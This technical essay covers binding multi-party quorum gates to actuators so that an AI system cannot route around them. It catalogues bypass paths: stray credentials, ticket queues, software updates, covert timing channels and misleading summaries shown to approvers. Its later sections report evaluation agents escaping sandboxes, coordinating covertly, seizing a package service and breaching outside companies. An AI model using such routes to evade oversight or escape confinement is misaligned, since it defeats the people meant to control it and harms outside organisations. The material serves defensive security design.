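# Binding quorum gates to actuators so an AI system cannot route around them

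## What a quorum gate on an actuator is for

A quorum gate lets a high-consequence action go ahead only when several authorised people approve it. Nuclear forces and the operators of the internet's naming system work under rules of this kind, and engineers now propose them for AI systems with enough authority to do serious damage. A gate protects only if it is bound to the actuator it guards, so that no command can reach the actuator another way. Binding the gate is harder than counting approvals, which is fairly well-understood engineering.

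### Effects, actuators, gates and quorums

An *effect* is a change in the world outside the AI system, such as money arriving in a supplier's account, a pump stopping, or a message appearing on a phone. A payment has its effect when the balance changes, not when the payment is drafted. An *actuator* is the last device, program or service that turns a command into an effect. For an electric garage door, it is the motor, not the button in the car. For a payment, it is the bank's ledger program. The definition says "last" because other commands may enter after any earlier check and cause an effect without passing that check.

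A *gate* is a component that lets a command through only under stated conditions. A cash machine has a gate that blocks withdrawals until the customer enters the right PIN. A *quorum*, written k of n, is the rule that at least k of n named approvers must agree. Many clubs require any two of their three trustees to sign before the bank pays out, so k is 2 and n is 3.

The smallest quorum is the two-person rule, best known from its use with nuclear weapons. In American missile silos, as President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes, a launch takes two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* says that no lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people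 to be present during any operation with a weapon, and requires them to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *dual authorization* entry uses almost the same wording for computer security. A colleague who turns the second key on request, but could not tell a wrong procedure from a right one, makes up the required number without providing the check the rule is meant to ensure.

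A larger quorum protects the key at the top of the system that translates internet names into addresses. Software around the world relies on this key's signatures. The key is kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Activating the device takes 3 of the 7 smart cards issued for it, so IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* requires three officers, among others, to attend when the operators use the key. The organisers try to have at least four officers in the room in case one cannot perform. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* also requires the officers to come from organisationally separate parties with no affiliation to the bodies that run the system. This makes the quorum much stronger than one drawn from seven employees of the same firm who all answer to one manager.

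### A service that can cut machines off the internet

A government might run an AI service to defend its networks so that it can respond as fast as attackers who use AI. Microsoft reported in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) that a state-linked group used an AI agent system called ARTEX to speed up its compromise of the software supplier ConnectWise, which opened a way to abuse credentials in many other organisations' Microsoft 365 systems.

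The imagined service reads traffic reports from the country's internet providers, looks for infected machines, and can order the providers' control programs to disconnect them. The effect is that a machine loses its connection. The actuator is the control program at the provider, which for brevity can go by the name of the switch. Disconnecting a dozen infected laptops is routine, and the service may do it unaided. Disconnecting thousands of machines is another matter, since some of them will be taking hospital bookings or running a water company's pumps. For a cut of that size a gate in front of the switch demands approval from 3 of 5 named officials. (The gate has to keep a running total, or a thousand small cuts would add up to a large one without a single vote.)

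The numbers 3 and 5 set two margins. Two officials who have gone wrong, through malice or error, cannot produce a cut between them, and two who are asleep or abroad cannot prevent one. Suppose that each of the five, faced with a cut that ought not to happen, mistakenly approves it with probability p = 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that three or more do so is

10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

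or about one bad proposal in 860, where a single official would let through one in 20. The price in availability is small. If each official is reachable nine times out of ten, at least three are reachable about 99% of the time. In the remaining 1% the gate should *fail closed*, which means that it blocks the action when approvals are missing or the gate itself is broken or in doubt. An infection may then spread for an hour longer than it needed to.

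Nearly all of that gain depends on the officials judging independently. If all five read the same misleading summary, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure moves back towards one in 20.

### Why one person is not enough

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, gives the classic statement of the reasoning. They called the principle separation of privilege and credited Roger Needham with seeing its relevance to computers. A mechanism that needs two keys is more secure than one that needs a single key, because different people or organisations can hold the two. When they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection, according to the passage reproduced in Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. There are recent cases of all three kinds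 of failure.

At about 8:05 on the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency began a routine drill during a shift change, and at 8:07 a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile went out across the state. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) attributed it to human error. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alerting system, investigated further. According to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the employee who sent the alert had missed or misunderstood the instruction that this was a drill, and believed the missile was real. The agency's procedures did not require a second officer to confirm the alert. Testifying to a congressional subcommittee for the FCC, Fowlkes (2018) said in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that staff noticed the mistake very quickly, but 38 minutes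 passed before a correction went out through the same system. The agency introduced a two-person rule that same day, for both drills and live alerts. A second officer would have stopped the alert only if they knew a drill was under way, so here too the protection depends on two people not sharing the same misunderstanding.

An outsider is most likely to gain control of a powerful switch by deception, using a stolen account. In March 2026 attackers struck Stryker, an American maker of medical technology. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* reports, citing a source familiar with the attack, that the intruders took over an administrator's account in the Microsoft service that manages the company's devices, used it to give themselves wider authority, and issued the service's ordinary wipe command. Almost 80,000 devices lost their data within hours, though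 the attackers claimed more than 200,000. They needed no malicious software because they used the company's own tool. A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to require approval from a second administrator account for actions such as wiping devices.

That advice is good, but it only counts accounts, so an intruder who can create accounts might be able to supply both approvals. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents. It is a working draft from one company and has no formal standing as an internet standard. By default, it requires the approvers to be different people, none of whom initiated the action. It always requires their signing keys to differ, so that one device enrolled under two names cannot be used to approve twice. Somebody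 must still check at enrolment that two names belong to two people.

In 2023 an engineer at Messer North America, an industrial gas supplier, breached the company's trust by locking its other administrators out of its New Jersey network and demanding $750,000. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports that the engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison and that records describe plans to target thousands of computers. Requiring two people for some actions guards against an insider who acts alone, whereas stronger passwords do not, because the insider already has legitimate access.

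An AI service with sole control of the switch would be exposed to all three failures at once, at national scale and at machine speed, which is the reason for requiring a quorum. Schrock argues that a two-person rule lets an organisation give an agent real authority, because neither a compromised or misaligned agent nor a single coerced approver can act alone. Schrock also says that a quorum cannot stop the required number of approvers from colluding, or someone from coercing them all. Requiring more signatures can even make matters worse if each approver assumes that the others have read the request. The draft therefore reserves quorums for actions that are both rare and grave, which is also why the dozen laptops can be left to the service.

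### Picking the lock and going round it

Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), observed that the two basic ways to foil any lock are to pick it or to bypass it. This applies to a car's ignition switch as well as to a permissive action link, the coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. A thief who works a false key into the ignition picks the lock, while one who starts the engine from the wiring bypasses it and leaves it in working order. According to Stein and Feaver, the weapon designers recognised from the beginning that protecting against bypass was the real challenge.

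Picking the network-defence service's gate would mean defeating its check by forging an official's approval, stealing three officials' keys, or exploiting a fault in the program that counts the votes. A *bypass* produces the effect by a path that does not go through the gate.

Suppose the check is perfect. The five officials keep their keys safe, nobody can forge a signature, and the counting program has no faults. Suppose also that the service needs traffic figures from the providers, and that years ago somebody gave it a maintenance credential for this purpose that also permits changes to customers' connections. The service can now disconnect a million machines without a vote, and the gate's log will show nothing wrong because no order ever reached the gate. The country's protection depends on the *smallest* number of people whose consent any path to the switch requires. That number is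 zero, because the credential requires nobody's consent, even though the gate requires three people's. Raising the quorum to 5 of 5 would not change it.

Schrock's draft treats a satisfied quorum as evidence of approval, not as proof of what was then executed. It also requires the component that carries out the action to check the whole quorum itself rather than trust the software that collected the signatures. This guards against that software falsely reporting a quorum, but not against a second component elsewhere that can carry out the same action without checking anything.

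Such a path can stay hidden for years. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that normal use does not reveal errors that leave unwanted access paths, because normal users do not try those paths. They added that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so to prove that a system meets it, one must show that one has anticipated every possible threat. A cryptographically flawless vote count is the kind of mechanism they called "logically impossible to defeat", and they warned that close attention to such mechanisms can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

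### What the design assumes about the AI

None of this requires the service to be hostile. An attacker can misdirect it by planting instructions in the outside text and data it reads (prompt injection). It may mistake the rush to buy concert tickets for an attack. Or it may pursue its task too literally. If told to stop an infection from spreading, it could disconnect every machine that could carry the infection, and a gate that waits for three officials to wake up would delay that task.

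The usual distinction between safety and security is hard to apply to this last case. Engineers build safety mechanisms against accidents and security mechanisms against determined adversaries. The second kind is much more demanding because an adversary, unlike a fire or a short circuit, looks for a way around the mechanism. A capable AI system pursuing a goal may also look for one, without malice, and use the maintenance credential because it works. A gate on such a system therefore has to meet the security standard, even if everyone involved is confident that the AI means no harm. A more ordinary reason for that standard is that somebody may steal the service's own account, as at Stryker, and the gate then faces a human attacker with access to everything the service could reach.

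It is therefore sensible to assume that the service, whatever its motives, can use any credential, program or connection available to it, works faster than the officials, and probably writes the summary they vote on. It cannot forge a cryptographically sound signature, and it is not one of the five.

The gate then does its job only if it meets three independent conditions. First, it must be on every path from the service to the switch. The maintenance credential violates this condition, and inspecting the gate would not reveal the problem. Second, the gate must pass an order only when three of the five officials have really approved that order. Stolen keys, faulty counting, or an approval reused for a different cut can defeat this check. Third, the officials must know what they are approving. Schrock describes a go-between that shows different approvers different versions of the same request,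 while all their signatures remain valid. Three officials could each approve what they believed was a cut of 200 infected office machines, and the properly signed order that reached the switch could list a hospital.

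## The condition that every path must pass through the gate

A gate binds an AI system only if every chain of causes from the system to the effect runs through the gate. We can check this with a directed graph whose nodes are programs, machines, credentials and people. An arrow leads from one node to another wherever the first can cause the second to act, even if it rarely does. If A is the AI system, G the gate and E the effect, the condition is that every path from A to E contains G. Equivalently, removing G leaves no path from A to E. Graph theorists then say that G *dominates* E.

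The arrow for a program that can alter the gate's code, keys or list of approvers is easy to draw wrongly. It should skip the gate and lead straight to whatever the gate guards, because the program can make the gate pass every order.

### Deleting the gate and searching

The test is an ordinary graph search.

1. Delete the gate, with every arrow into or out of it.
2. Mark the AI system.
3. Mark every node that an arrow from a marked node leads to, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
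4. Look at the effect. If it has a mark, the arrows that led there form a bypass. If it has none, the condition holds for this graph.

The search follows each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the total number of nodes and arrows, and a laptop can handle millions of them. If several gates guard the same effect, the search has to run with all of them deleted. Running the search once with the gate in place is also a useful check on the graph. The AI system can cause the effect when the approvers agree, so if this search doesn't reach the effect, the graph is missing an arrow.

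Mistakes in the drawing are not equally costly. A superfluous arrow wastes an engineer's afternoon, while a missing one can produce a clean result for a system that has a bypass. Doubtful arrows should therefore go in. (Finding them all in a networked system is a hard problem of its own.)

### The network-defence service as a graph

Suppose somebody has found and revoked the network-defence service's maintenance credential, and the gate still stands in front of the switch. The service also submits fixes for faults it finds in the switch's software, and writes tickets for the provider's operator about problems that need a person. The graph of this system has eight nodes and nine arrows.

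| Arrow | How the first causes the second to act |
|---|---|
| service → gate | requests a large cut |
| gate → switch | forwards an order that three officials have approved |
| switch → lost connection | drops the customer's line |
| service → code repository | submits a fix for the switch's software |
| code repository → update server | supplies the code for the next release |
| update server → switch | installs the release |
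| service → ticket queue | describes a problem and suggests a remedy |
| ticket queue → operator | supplies the work for the shift |
| operator → switch | types commands at the maintenance console |

With the gate removed, a search from the service still reaches the lost connection by two paths, so the gate fails the test. One path runs through the code repository and the update server, and the other runs through the ticket queue and the operator. Both then pass through the switch. Revoking the service's right to submit code would remove only the first path.

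The ticket bypass needs the agreement of one person, the operator, who may reasonably take a ticket from the national defence service for an instruction. If automated tests alone decide which fixes enter a release, the update bypass needs nobody's agreement, as with the maintenance credential.

The test is deliberately pessimistic about operators. The arrow from the queue to the operator overstates the service's influence, because a sensible operator would query a ticket that asked for thirty thousand disconnections. The test still treats any surviving path as a possible bypass, and an engineer who wants to rule it out has to name what would stop it, such as a console with no command for bulk disconnection. Relying on the operator to notice is weaker, because an attacker or a capable AI system could split the request into many plausible tickets.

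### Moving the gate into the switch

The gate can instead sit inside the switch's own program, directly in front of the routine that drops lines. The routine then runs a large cut only after three officials' signatures have been checked, wherever the command came from. This closes the ticket route, because a command typed at the console also reaches the gate and fails without the signatures. It also closes routes that nobody has mapped, including any forgotten credential that only lets its holder send commands to the switch.

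The update route stays open, because a new release of the switch's software now replaces the gate too. The test wrongly passes if the diagram shows the gate and the switch as one box and the update server's arrow points to it, because deleting the box also deletes the arrow. Under the rule for programs that can alter the gate, the update server's arrow goes to the disconnection routine instead. The search then finds a path from the service through the repository, the update server and the routine to the lost connection.

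To close this route, the installed gate can require the same three signatures on a new release before the switch accepts it. An update is harder to judge than other requests, because an official can read a list of machines but usually can't read forty thousand lines of changed code. Recovery modes that reinstall the software after a failed update need the same signature check.

Another actuator may also produce the same effect. For example, a provider's billing program might block the lines of customers who have not paid, using equipment other than the switch. A gate in the switch would not stop an AI system from cutting off customers by marking their accounts as unpaid. The search will find that path only if the graph's target is the lost connection rather than the switch.

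### Many ways out, few ways in

The alternative is a gate close to the AI system that checks everything leaving it. The small graph has three arrows leaving the service and three entering the switch, but in practice the number leaving the service grows. Each new tool, mailbox or data feed adds one, and the person who connects it is probably not thinking about disconnections. The ways into the switch change only when the provider changes its equipment, and the provider's engineers may be able to list them. A gate near the service would also have to treat bug fixes and tickets as possible disconnections. Either the officials would have to vote on all of them, or a program would have to decide which ones are dangerous, and the protection would then depend on that program's judgement.

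Gates near the actuators also have drawbacks. A country with 40 internet providers needs 40 of them, and the service can cut off the customers of any provider that has not installed one. Each gate also has no record of what happens at other providers. If each allows up to 900 disconnections without a vote, the service can disconnect 36,000 machines without one. Keeping the national total below 1,000 would require a limit of about 25 per provider, or a shared counter that all 40 gates rely on. A gate near the service can easily track that total, and it may catch harmful actions that no actuator gate covers. It makes sense to use the gates at the actuators to guarantee enforcement, and the one near the service to track totals and give early warning.

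### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Such a design needs what Anderson (1972) called a reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. Anderson required that it be tamper-proof, that every access invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

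The requirement that every access invoke the monitor is the graph condition, and the requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor is why the graph has arrows that skip the gate. Keeping the monitor small makes it possible to establish the other two requirements. Since ordinary use does not reveal a bypass, Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that somebody has to inspect a protection mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if it is small and simple. The part of a quorum gate that checks signatures and releases the order should therefore contain nothing else. The web page where officials read requests, the database of past votes and the program that sends reminders belong outside it, where a fault in them cannot release an order.

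Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement *complete mediation*, and the term is still used. It means that the system checks every access to every protected object for authority. They included access during initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Suppose the switch reads a file of blocked customers whenever it restarts. If the service can write to that file, it can have a customer disconnected at the next restart without going through the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder also required a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and they distrusted designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. A gate that keeps using last month's list of officials will accept votes from an official who has since left.

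Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires a system to list what it permits and refuse the rest. A gate that instead lists the dangerous commands will stop "disconnect" but may pass an instruction to set a customer's speed to zero. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed. If a list of permissions is wrong, it tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains.

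### When permissions can change

A graph may be out of date within days, because programs and people can pass permissions on. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this by asking whether a user called O'Hara could access file X in any way. Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. The same checks are needed to determine whether the service could access the switch.

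Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed that no general method can determine whether a permission system is safe. They modelled permissions as a table in which each row is an active party, such as a program, each column is something a party might act on, and each cell holds the rights that the row's party has over the column's item. Only a fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. The table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right into a cell that did not already hold it.

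The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The table's rows stand for the cells of the machine's tape, and ownership links each row to the next. One right records the symbol in a cell, another records the machine's state and position, and each command carries out one step of the machine's program. Creating a new row lengthens the tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide for every table whether the right will leak. Harrison and colleagues also showed that there is a fixed set of commands for which the question is undecidable.

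This means a designer cannot buy a tool that decides whether every permission system is safe. Harrison and colleagues note that it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. Forbidding the creation of new accounts and objects makes the question decidable, but it is then complete for polynomial space, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time. They also found that the question is decidable when each command performs only one operation, though they thought this case too restricted to model interesting systems. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later reported two errors in the original paper, one in an argument about that restricted case, and supplied a corrected proof, but the main theorem still holds.

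The 1976 paper recommends that, before asking whether a right can leak, one delete the parties trusted not to give it away, because otherwise the answer is trivially yes. This advice applies directly here. The officials in the example can authorise a cut by design, so the graph test begins by deleting the gate to check whether the service can obtain that power without them.

### Rules simple enough to check

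Restricting how permissions can spread avoids this problem. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that simple-looking protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, and that people who argue informally about them overlook subtleties an adversary can exploit. They studied the take-grant model, which represents permissions as arrows in a graph and has only four rules. A party can *take* a right from a node over which it holds the take right, *grant* a right to a node over which it holds the grant right, *create* a new node, or *remove* its own rights. Lipton and Snyder (1977) treated the same problem in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that, under these rules, deciding whether a right can reach a given party takes time proportional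 to the size of the graph, even though parties may create any number of new nodes.

The rules can let a program gain rights from another program that seems only able to take rights from it, which is easy to miss by eye. Suppose a management program may command the switch and may take any right that the service holds. If the two cooperate, the service can also gain the right to command the switch. It first creates a folder over which it holds take and grant rights. The manager takes the grant right over the folder from the service and uses it to grant the folder the right to command the switch. The service then takes that right from the folder. Bishop notes that between active parties that cooperate, neither the direction of a take or grant arrow nor its label matters. A designer should therefore read every such link between two programs as running both ways.

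The manager has to perform two of those steps, but it need not be malicious. In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) allowed for the owner of a right being tricked into helping someone steal it. He also derived the exact minimum number of parties who must act for a right to reach a given node, and an algorithm that finds it. This minimum is useful to compare with the size of a quorum. If the service can acquire the right to command the switch with the help of one program that can be tricked, it can bypass the requirement for three officials.

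The take-grant model gives fast answers because its rules are limited. One party starts each rule, and no rule can include a condition such as "three of five have signed". A designer therefore has to treat the gate as a trusted node, delete it from the graph, and check that the rest of the permission system follows rules no more expressive than these. This is sometimes feasible. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* used an extended version of the model to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system, and concluded that the extended model can be used for this purpose.

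Even a perfect audit of rights would miss the ticket route, because the operator uses their own right over the switch and the service never acquires one. Bishop handles such cases with separate rules for the flow of information. One of these rules covers a party writing to a node that another party reads, and the ticket queue is such a node. Bishop also assumes that any transfer of information that could happen has happened, which is as pessimistic as including doubtful arrows in the graph. An organisation that reviews only who holds which permissions therefore leaves these information flows out of its graph.

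### What the seL4 proof adds

Bishop calls a model safe if it allows no leak, and a system secure only if it correctly implements a safe model. Proofs of security are much rarer than proofs of safety because it is hard to show that an implementation is correct.

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls how programs reach memory, devices and each other. Each program on seL4 holds a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that permit particular operations on particular objects. The rules for passing capabilities on descend from the take-grant model. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. In 2011 Thomas Sewell and colleagues built on it to prove two further properties. *Integrity* means that a program can change only the memory and kernel objects that the access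 policy allows. *Authority confinement* means that no sequence of calls to the kernel can give a program authority beyond that policy.

Suppose the service, the gate and the driver for the line equipment run as separate programs on one seL4 machine, and only the gate holds a capability to write to the driver. It is then formally proven that the service cannot write to the driver directly, whatever code the service runs. Few other systems can provide such a proof.

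The theorem applies only if the hardware behaves as the proof models it and the boot code and a small amount of hand-written assembly code are correct. Some devices write to memory directly, without the processor's usual checks, so the designer has to disable them, trust them or confine them with separate hardware. The capabilities that programs hold at the start must match the policy. The policy must also not let a program pass capabilities across a boundary it is supposed to enforce, or the two sides count as one. The designer must still choose a good policy. If the policy allows an update program to overwrite the driver, the proof still holds even though that program provides a way around the gate. The proof covers only one machine, so it excludes the ticket queue and the operator.

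### What "non-bypassable" means in a gate for AI agents

Developers of gates for AI agents often call them non-bypassable. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) defines the term unusually explicitly. Faramesh is software that sits between an agent's reasoning and its tools. It converts each proposed action into a standard form, compares it with a policy and the current state of the system, and decides whether to permit, defer or deny it. A deferred action can wait for human approval, after which the software evaluates it again. Fatmi defines non-bypassability to mean that no action with external side effects executes before this evaluation, and classes any path around the evaluation as non-conformant.

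This definition is sound, but it doesn't establish whether a given installation has a bypass. Under Fatmi's own lemma, non-bypassability holds if and only if the gate is on the execution path of every action that has an effect, so a system with a bypass doesn't qualify. The proof sketch against an adversary who tries to get round the gate assumes that no tool is reachable through credentials, network paths or privileges that avoid it. Non-bypassability depends entirely on this assumption about deployment. Fatmi classes a violation as misdeployment, which is reasonable for an architecture but of little help to whoever runs the switch.

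Fatmi also tested attempts to bypass the gate. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 calls through a different software library. Fatmi had equipped the tool to reject any request without a signed permit, so the results are evidence that this check works, but not that an organisation has no second tool without the check. A separate measurement, with no bypass attempts under way, gave a score of 0.9993. By Fatmi's formula, this means that about 7 in 10,000 execution attempts ended in an execution without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose.

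Fatmi's assumptions about which components must be trusted are in some tension. Fatmi places the tools outside the trusted computing base (the set of components that must all work correctly for the protection to hold) and describes them as possibly adversarial. But the guarantee also depends on whatever carries out an action following the gate's decision. A switch that acts despite a refusal defeats the gate, so at least the part of the switch that responds to refusals belongs inside the trusted computing base.

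Where the software runs matters for the same reason. Fatmi offers versions that run inside the agent's own program, beside it on the same machine, or as a proxy between the agent and its tools. The choice affects who can avoid or alter the gate's decisions, though Fatmi maintains that it does not affect what they mean. Fatmi concedes that the version inside the agent's program assumes an intact host, and an agent that can run code there may be able to change the gate. A proxy helps only if the network offers no other route to the tools. The most useful measure, which is among Fatmi's optional implementation notes, is to issue credentials only after a permit and make each one valid only for the permitted action. An agent that holds no standing credential for the switch has far fewer ways to reach it.

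Even a perfect installation would leave the ticket route open. Writing a ticket or submitting a bug fix is itself an action, so Faramesh would evaluate it and, under any workable policy, permit it. Thousands of machines could then lose their connections without three officials agreeing, even though every action of the service had gone through the gate. Fatmi excludes hidden side effects of tools from the guarantee, and Faramesh authorises single actions, not plans. A quorum on cutting connections therefore has to be enforced at the point where they are cut.

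## Why the channels of a networked AI system are hard to list

The graph test can find a bypass only if the graph contains it, so the designer must list every *effect channel*, meaning any route, intended or not, by which an AI system's outputs can cause an effect. The list may be short for a program on a single isolated machine. The network-defence service has mailboxes, data feeds and human colleagues, and many of its channels are inside systems that its operators do not run.

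### Eight kinds of channel

The table gives one way each kind of channel can end in a lost connection. The last column shows what an auditor would learn about it from a list of the service's own permissions.

| Kind of channel | Example | What the permission list shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | The service orders the switch to drop a line | The right to drop lines |
| Credential within reach | An engineer leaves a console password in a log that the service reads | The right to read logs |
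| Shared storage that other programs act on | The service adds addresses to a list of hostile machines, and providers' firewalls block everything on it | The right to edit a list |
| Published software | The service publishes a free clean-up tool, and hospitals install it | The right to publish |
| Other AI agents | A provider's repair agent reads the service's advisories and carries them out | The right to send advisories |
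| People | A contractor unplugs a cabinet after a convincing email or a payment | A mailbox, perhaps a budget |
| Delayed action | The service changes a setting that a router applies when it next restarts, months later | The right to edit a setting |
| Covert channel | The service varies how hard it works the processor, and another program reads the slowdowns as a message | Nothing |

Only the entry for direct commands specifies the effect. For the other entries, the effect depends on what somebody does with the service's output, which can change without the operators knowing. If a provider starts loading the list of hostile machines into its firewall, it creates a new channel even though the service's permissions haven't changed.

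### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists ran into this difficulty when programs still shared a single machine. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and listed all the leaks he could think of.

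Some channels are obvious. The program can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can open, or send the owner a message. It can also encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Other channels use things that people don't usually think of as communication. If the operating system stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, a program can signal by opening and closing files. It can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which changes the machine's speed in a way another program can detect. This last channel is slow and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through reliably as long as the program has some effect on the machine's speed.

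Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this, but Lampson thought that rule quite impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak. His more usable rule, *transitivity*, is that if a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and its builders have to find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his own examples as a sufficient list only for the sake of argument.

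A quorum gate is meant to control effects rather than the flow of information, which was Lampson's concern. This makes the problem easier, because a covert signal disconnects nobody unless something receives it and acts on it. But very little information is enough to do harm. An internet address in the older, still common format is 32 bits long, so a channel that carries one bit per second could send the addresses of a thousand machines in about nine hours. If the receiving program already has the list, a single bit can trigger the action.

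### The confused deputy

A channel can also run through a program that has more authority than whoever asks it to act. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

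Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmer wrote it. Hardy wrote that the code for the debugging output became wrong when the engineers added the permission, and that to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had one authority from the user and another from its own licence, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities.

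Hardy's remedy was capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that seL4 also uses. The user hands the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and the capability both identifies the file and permits writing to it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

The network-defence service has many potential deputies, including the billing program, which can block the lines of customers marked as unpaid. A reviewer would approve the program's right to block lines or the service's right to correct customer records if looking at either one alone. If the billing program could act on the service's corrections only with authority that the service supplied, the service could not cut a line by marking a customer as unpaid, because it has no authority to block lines. But every deputy on the path would have to work like this, and the operator who reads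 the ticket queue cannot.

### How a package service became a way out

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit software flaws. It runs them as agents in *sandboxes*, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package service that supplies copies of public software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how this service became both a route to the internet and a message board for agents that were not supposed to communicate.

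On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed files it could not reach to do its task, so it tried to get out through the package service. It failed but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking for a missing file, and from the next day other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the service, and on 26 June they gained administrator control of it.

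People at OpenAI saw signs of this at least three times. Around 26 May, an internal team observed the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had made the service unavailable, responders found that the agents had taken it over. They shut it down, rebuilt it, revoked the credential all the agents shared, and blocked the paths they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the agents communicating with each other, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

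The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through it again, using a previously unknown flaw. Later that day they used a different feature of the same service to set up a new message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find material to help with their tests. The agents could post messages using only the permissions they needed to install software. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, the package service was never designed to keep its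 users from communicating. Unlike reaching the internet, talking to each other did not require the agents to break anything.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not known its agents were behind the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

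On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used it to regain administrator control. Lampson started by assuming that a confined program has no memory from one call to the next, but each of these agents could start afresh and still use what others had learned, because the service had stored it.

OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough if programs can reach shared services with "transitive paths" to the outside. This is Lampson's transitivity rule, which requires any service a confined program calls to be either trustworthy or confined itself. The package service violated the rule because it was neither.

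### A path nobody knew was open, and one left open on purpose

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, which belonged to an outside partner, connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

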